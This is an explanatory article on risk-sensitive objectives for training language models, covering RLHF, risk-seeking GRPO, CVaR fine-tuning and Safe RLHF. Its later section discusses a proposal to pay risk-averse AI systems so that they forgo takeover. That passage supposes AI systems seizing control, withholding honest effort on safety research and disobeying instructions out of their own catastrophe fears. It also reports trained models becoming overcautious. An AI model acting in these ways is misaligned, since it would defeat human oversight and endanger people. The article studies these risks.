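The entropic value also appears, with the sign of β reversed, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common way of training language models on human preferences. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages. Developers first train a model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to increase its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting version. The penalty keeps the text fluent and limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward model.

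### The log-average in penalised training

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y. Let π₀ be the starting model's probabilities over responses and π those of the trained model. Training tries to maximise

E_π[r] − λ × D(π‖π₀)

where D is the relative entropy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it β.) Now reweight the starting model so that better responses become more likely:

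π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = E_π₀[e^(r/λ)]

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for every π,

E_π[r] − λ D(π‖π₀) = λ ln Z − λ D(π‖π\*)

The last term is zero when π is π\* and lowers the score otherwise. The best achievable score is therefore

λ × ln E_π₀[e^(r/λ)]

which is the entropic value with β = −1/λ. The derivation is the same as for the dual formula, except that the developer picks the distribution to make the average high, where the imaginary opponent picked it to make the average low.

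Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and λ is 0.1. The starting model's average reward is 0.01. The ideal trained model solves the problem 99.55% of the time and achieves the best possible score, 0.54, which is its average reward of 0.996 minus a penalty of 0.456. These are the numbers for the 1% chance of losing 100 at β = 0.1, divided by 100 and with the sign changed.

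A negative β normally indicates a taste for risk, but here it only describes how useful the starting model is for training. Variety in the starting model's rewards helps because training can select the better outputs. A starting model that earned exactly 0.01 every time would have a best score of 0.01, because training would have nothing better to select.

The objective is still linear in the trained model's rewards. Two trained models with the same average reward and the same drift get the same score, even if one of them occasionally produces a terrible response. If a response has uncertain consequences, such as a recommendation to buy a stock, and its reward is the average over those consequences, the objective is neutral about that uncertainty too. Whether a trained model will recommend gambles therefore depends on which recommendations earn reward, and the identity doesn't imply that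 it will.

Language generation also differs from the safe-or-risky example because, as Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, the next state is the text so far plus the new token (a word or part of a word), with probability 1. If the reward depends only on the text, all the randomness for a given prompt comes from the model's own choices. Without the drift penalty, always giving the response with the highest reward is then the best policy for the average, for the worst case and for every β. A risk parameter can still matter, because it affects how training reaches that policy and which prompts improve first.

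### Seeking risk to find new solutions

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more accurate but less varied. The model gets better at the kinds of solution it already favours and may never find others. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, address this with a risk-seeking exponential objective. Writing b for −β, so that a positive b means seeking risk, they maximise the average over prompts of

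(1/b) × ln E[e^(br)]

They build on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. In the version they use, a response's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Their method changes only this weight, to

(1/b) × ( e^(br) / (group mean of e^(br)) − 1 )

Suppose that b is 2 and that one response in 16 is correct on a hard problem. The correct response then has a weight of 2.14 instead of 0.94. On an easy problem where 15 of the 16 are correct, each correct response has a weight of 0.029 instead of 0.063, and the wrong one has a weight of −0.43 instead of −0.94. Overall, the hard problem has five times as much influence as the easy one, whereas GRPO gives them equal influence.

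When answers are either right or wrong, the objective changes only how much emphasis each prompt gets. If the model is right with probability p, the objective's value for that prompt is (1/b) × ln(1 + p(e^b − 1)). This value rises with p, so on any single prompt the objective ranks models by accuracy, just as average reward does. But it rises faster when p is small. At b = 2, an extra percentage point of accuracy counts 7.4 times as much on a prompt that the model almost always fails as on one that it almost always solves.

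With graded rewards, the exponential objective can also help training escape a mediocre solution. Jiang and colleagues prove that an ordinary update can make the best response less likely. Suppose a model gives the best response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.6) 80% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. One ordinary update with a step size of 1 reinforces the mediocre response so strongly that the probability of the best one falls to 0.95%. With the exponential objective at b = 8, it rises to 1.04%. Jiang and colleagues also ran a test with 100 possible actions, starting the learner at an action with a reward of 0.6 when the best had a reward of 1. The learner stayed there when b was below 4 and found the best action when b was 4 or more, though very large values slowed learning.

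They then trained five language models on mathematics problems and tested them on six sets of competition-style problems. The next table gives average results for three of the models. The last two columns show the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | Exponential, one attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | Exponential, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
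| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

The gains with 32 attempts are consistent, and accuracy with a single attempt stayed level or improved. Two earlier methods that directly optimise success over several attempts beat the exponential objective on the 7B model with 32 attempts (51.0% and 49.8%), but did slightly worse than GRPO with a single attempt. The exponential objective was also slightly worse on easy problems. About 3% of problems went from always solved under GRPO to usually solved, while 1% went the other way. With several hundred attempts, two of the five models still did no better than they had before any reinforcement learning.

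This approach suits mathematics because a wrong attempt does no harm and a checker can pick out the correct one. When any single response could cause damage, making 32 varied attempts increases the risk.

### Training against the worst outputs

Chaudhary and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. Their algorithm samples a batch of responses and at first updates the model using all of them, so that it also learns what good responses look like. It then gradually narrows the selection to the chosen fraction with the lowest returns.

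The tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one task, it had to continue a film review in a positive tone, however negative the opening was. In the other two tasks, it had to continue internet text without toxic language. A bad outcome was a low score from an automatic classifier of sentiment or toxicity. The table shows average scores (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts.

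| Task | GPT-2 without fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments (lack of toxicity) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (lack of toxicity) | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

However, the text was slightly less natural. On film reviews, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of real text, rose from 44.3 under ordinary RLHF to 47.4. Training on smaller fractions raised both the reward and the perplexity. The film-review scores varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5.

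Each batch mixes many prompts, so the lowest returns probably come mostly from the hardest prompts rather than from rare bad responses to ordinary ones. In this respect the method resembles Jiang and colleagues' risk-seeking method, which also shifts training towards prompts that the model handles badly.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) defined the worst fraction separately for each prompt. They trained a single model that takes the fraction as an extra input, so that a user can adjust its caution without retraining. At 70 million parameters, the single model did almost as well as models trained separately for each fraction. Giving a model without this training written instructions on how cautious to be worked much less well.

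Their comparisons also show the downside of caution. The next table compares two models trained with the earlier risk-averse method. One was trained on the worst 90% of outputs, which is close to ordinary training, and the other on the worst 10%.

| Score | Evaluated on | Trained on worst 90% | Trained on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (higher is better) | Worst 20% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
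| | Worst 80% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Harmlessness (higher is better) | Worst 20% | 5.57 | 8.48 |
| | Worst 80% | 8.74 | 9.14 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | Worst 20% | 0.292 | 0.105 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The cautious model had a lower broader average for sentiment, but the difference of 0.10 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 between runs. For harmlessness and toxicity, the cautious model was better on both measures. This is possible because a single response can be best on every criterion at once, so more training on the worst outputs need not make the others worse.

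These scores are averages over bad outputs, so they don't measure how often dangerous responses occur. They also depend on automatic classifiers that can be wrong, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The fractions are also large. Even at 10%, a response that occurs once in a million samples has almost no influence on training.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) modifies Safe RLHF, which trains separate models of helpfulness and harm and limits the average harm. It replaces that limit with a comparison of the full distributions of harm scores from the starting model and the trained model. The method ranks both sets of scores from lowest to highest, adds up the improvements at each rank, and requires the total to exceed a threshold. Designers can give more weight to the worst ranks. In tests, the resulting models were about as helpful as those trained with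 Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on a separate set of harmful requests.

This constraint can fail to rule out rare disasters because it counts only the ranks at which the trained model is less harmful than the starting model. Suppose every response of the starting model has a harm score of 1, while the trained model scores 0 on 99% of responses and 1,000 on the rest. The counted improvement is 0.99, so the trained model passes any threshold up to that level. Its average harm is 10, which a limit on the average could have caught.

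### Teaching an agent to prefer the modest gain

A model's attitude to gambles is separate from the risk measure used to train it. Developers can reward cautious choices under an ordinary risk-neutral objective, and the model may learn to be cautious. Forethought's proposal to give AI systems exponential utility over their own resources relies on this.

Suppose a system has the wrong goals and a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it is risk-neutral about resources, the developer would have to offer it more than half of everything to cooperate. If it has exponential utility with β = 0.01 per dollar, the earlier offer of $394 is enough. That is equivalent to a stream of payments of about 10 cents a day, discounted at 10% a year. Small payments could also buy honest effort. If doing a piece of safety research well would lower the system's chance of a successful takeover from 50%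 to 49%, a risk-neutral system would want almost 2% of everything in return, while the system with exponential utility would want $1.99.

Forethought favours exponential utility partly because a system with this utility function makes the same choices regardless of any guaranteed amounts or independent risks it already has. A trainer can therefore tell which answer is correct without knowing what the system already owns or expects to receive. Pooling many independent gambles also gives the system no reason to be less cautious.

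The scheme fails if the system is more confident that a takeover would succeed than that it would be paid. Forethought accepts that this may be true of extremely powerful systems. The scheme is meant for the less powerful ones that come earlier.

A more awkward objection is that the aversion to catastrophe that makes exponential utility attractive could also make a system disobedient. If the system cares about human welfare, it might refuse any instruction that slightly raises the probability of a terrible outcome. Forethought even considers the possibility that it would try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Paying the system helps if it expects that it could use the payment to soften a catastrophe. If it is 90% sure of this, it will tolerate instructions that raise the risk about tenfold. But when the initial risk is tiny, an ordinary instruction might raise it a thousandfold.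 The proposal therefore advises against combining exponential utility with a goal of maximising welfare.

One could also object that developers able to instil this preference reliably could instil good goals instead. Forethought replies that risk aversion is an easier target, because many degrees of it would work and trainers can check choices between gambles exactly. This is plausible for small gambles, but it is much less certain that the preference would carry over to a real opportunity to take power, which nobody can safely train a model on.

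In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether two Qwen and two Gemma models could be taught such a preference. They wrote short descriptions of an agent with β = 0.01 per dollar and put them in the instructions of a copy of each model. They then trained the original, without those instructions, to match the copy's word probabilities on open-ended questions about uncertain decisions.

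One of their test questions shows how extreme this β is at high stakes. The model chooses between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The answer key marks the first gamble as correct, although its average is about $665,000 lower than the second's. An agent with β = 0.01 values each gamble at a loss of roughly $69,800 and prefers the first by $45. In effect, it compares only the probabilities of the worst outcome.

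Training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though the Gemma models learned the description much more fully than the Qwen models did. The researchers also tested changes to the question format, such as replacing numerical probabilities with words or requiring the model to act through a software tool. In these tests, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the risk-averse action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for methods trained directly on the original format. On the Gemma models, those methods did as well as the new method or better. The new method's Qwen figures come from the best of twelve descriptions, which favours it in the comparison.

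The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. In the Gemma models, the caution also spread strongly to computing time and more weakly to lives saved and users' money. Forethought's proposal concerns only the system's own resources, and a user may well want an adviser that is less cautious with the user's money than with its own.
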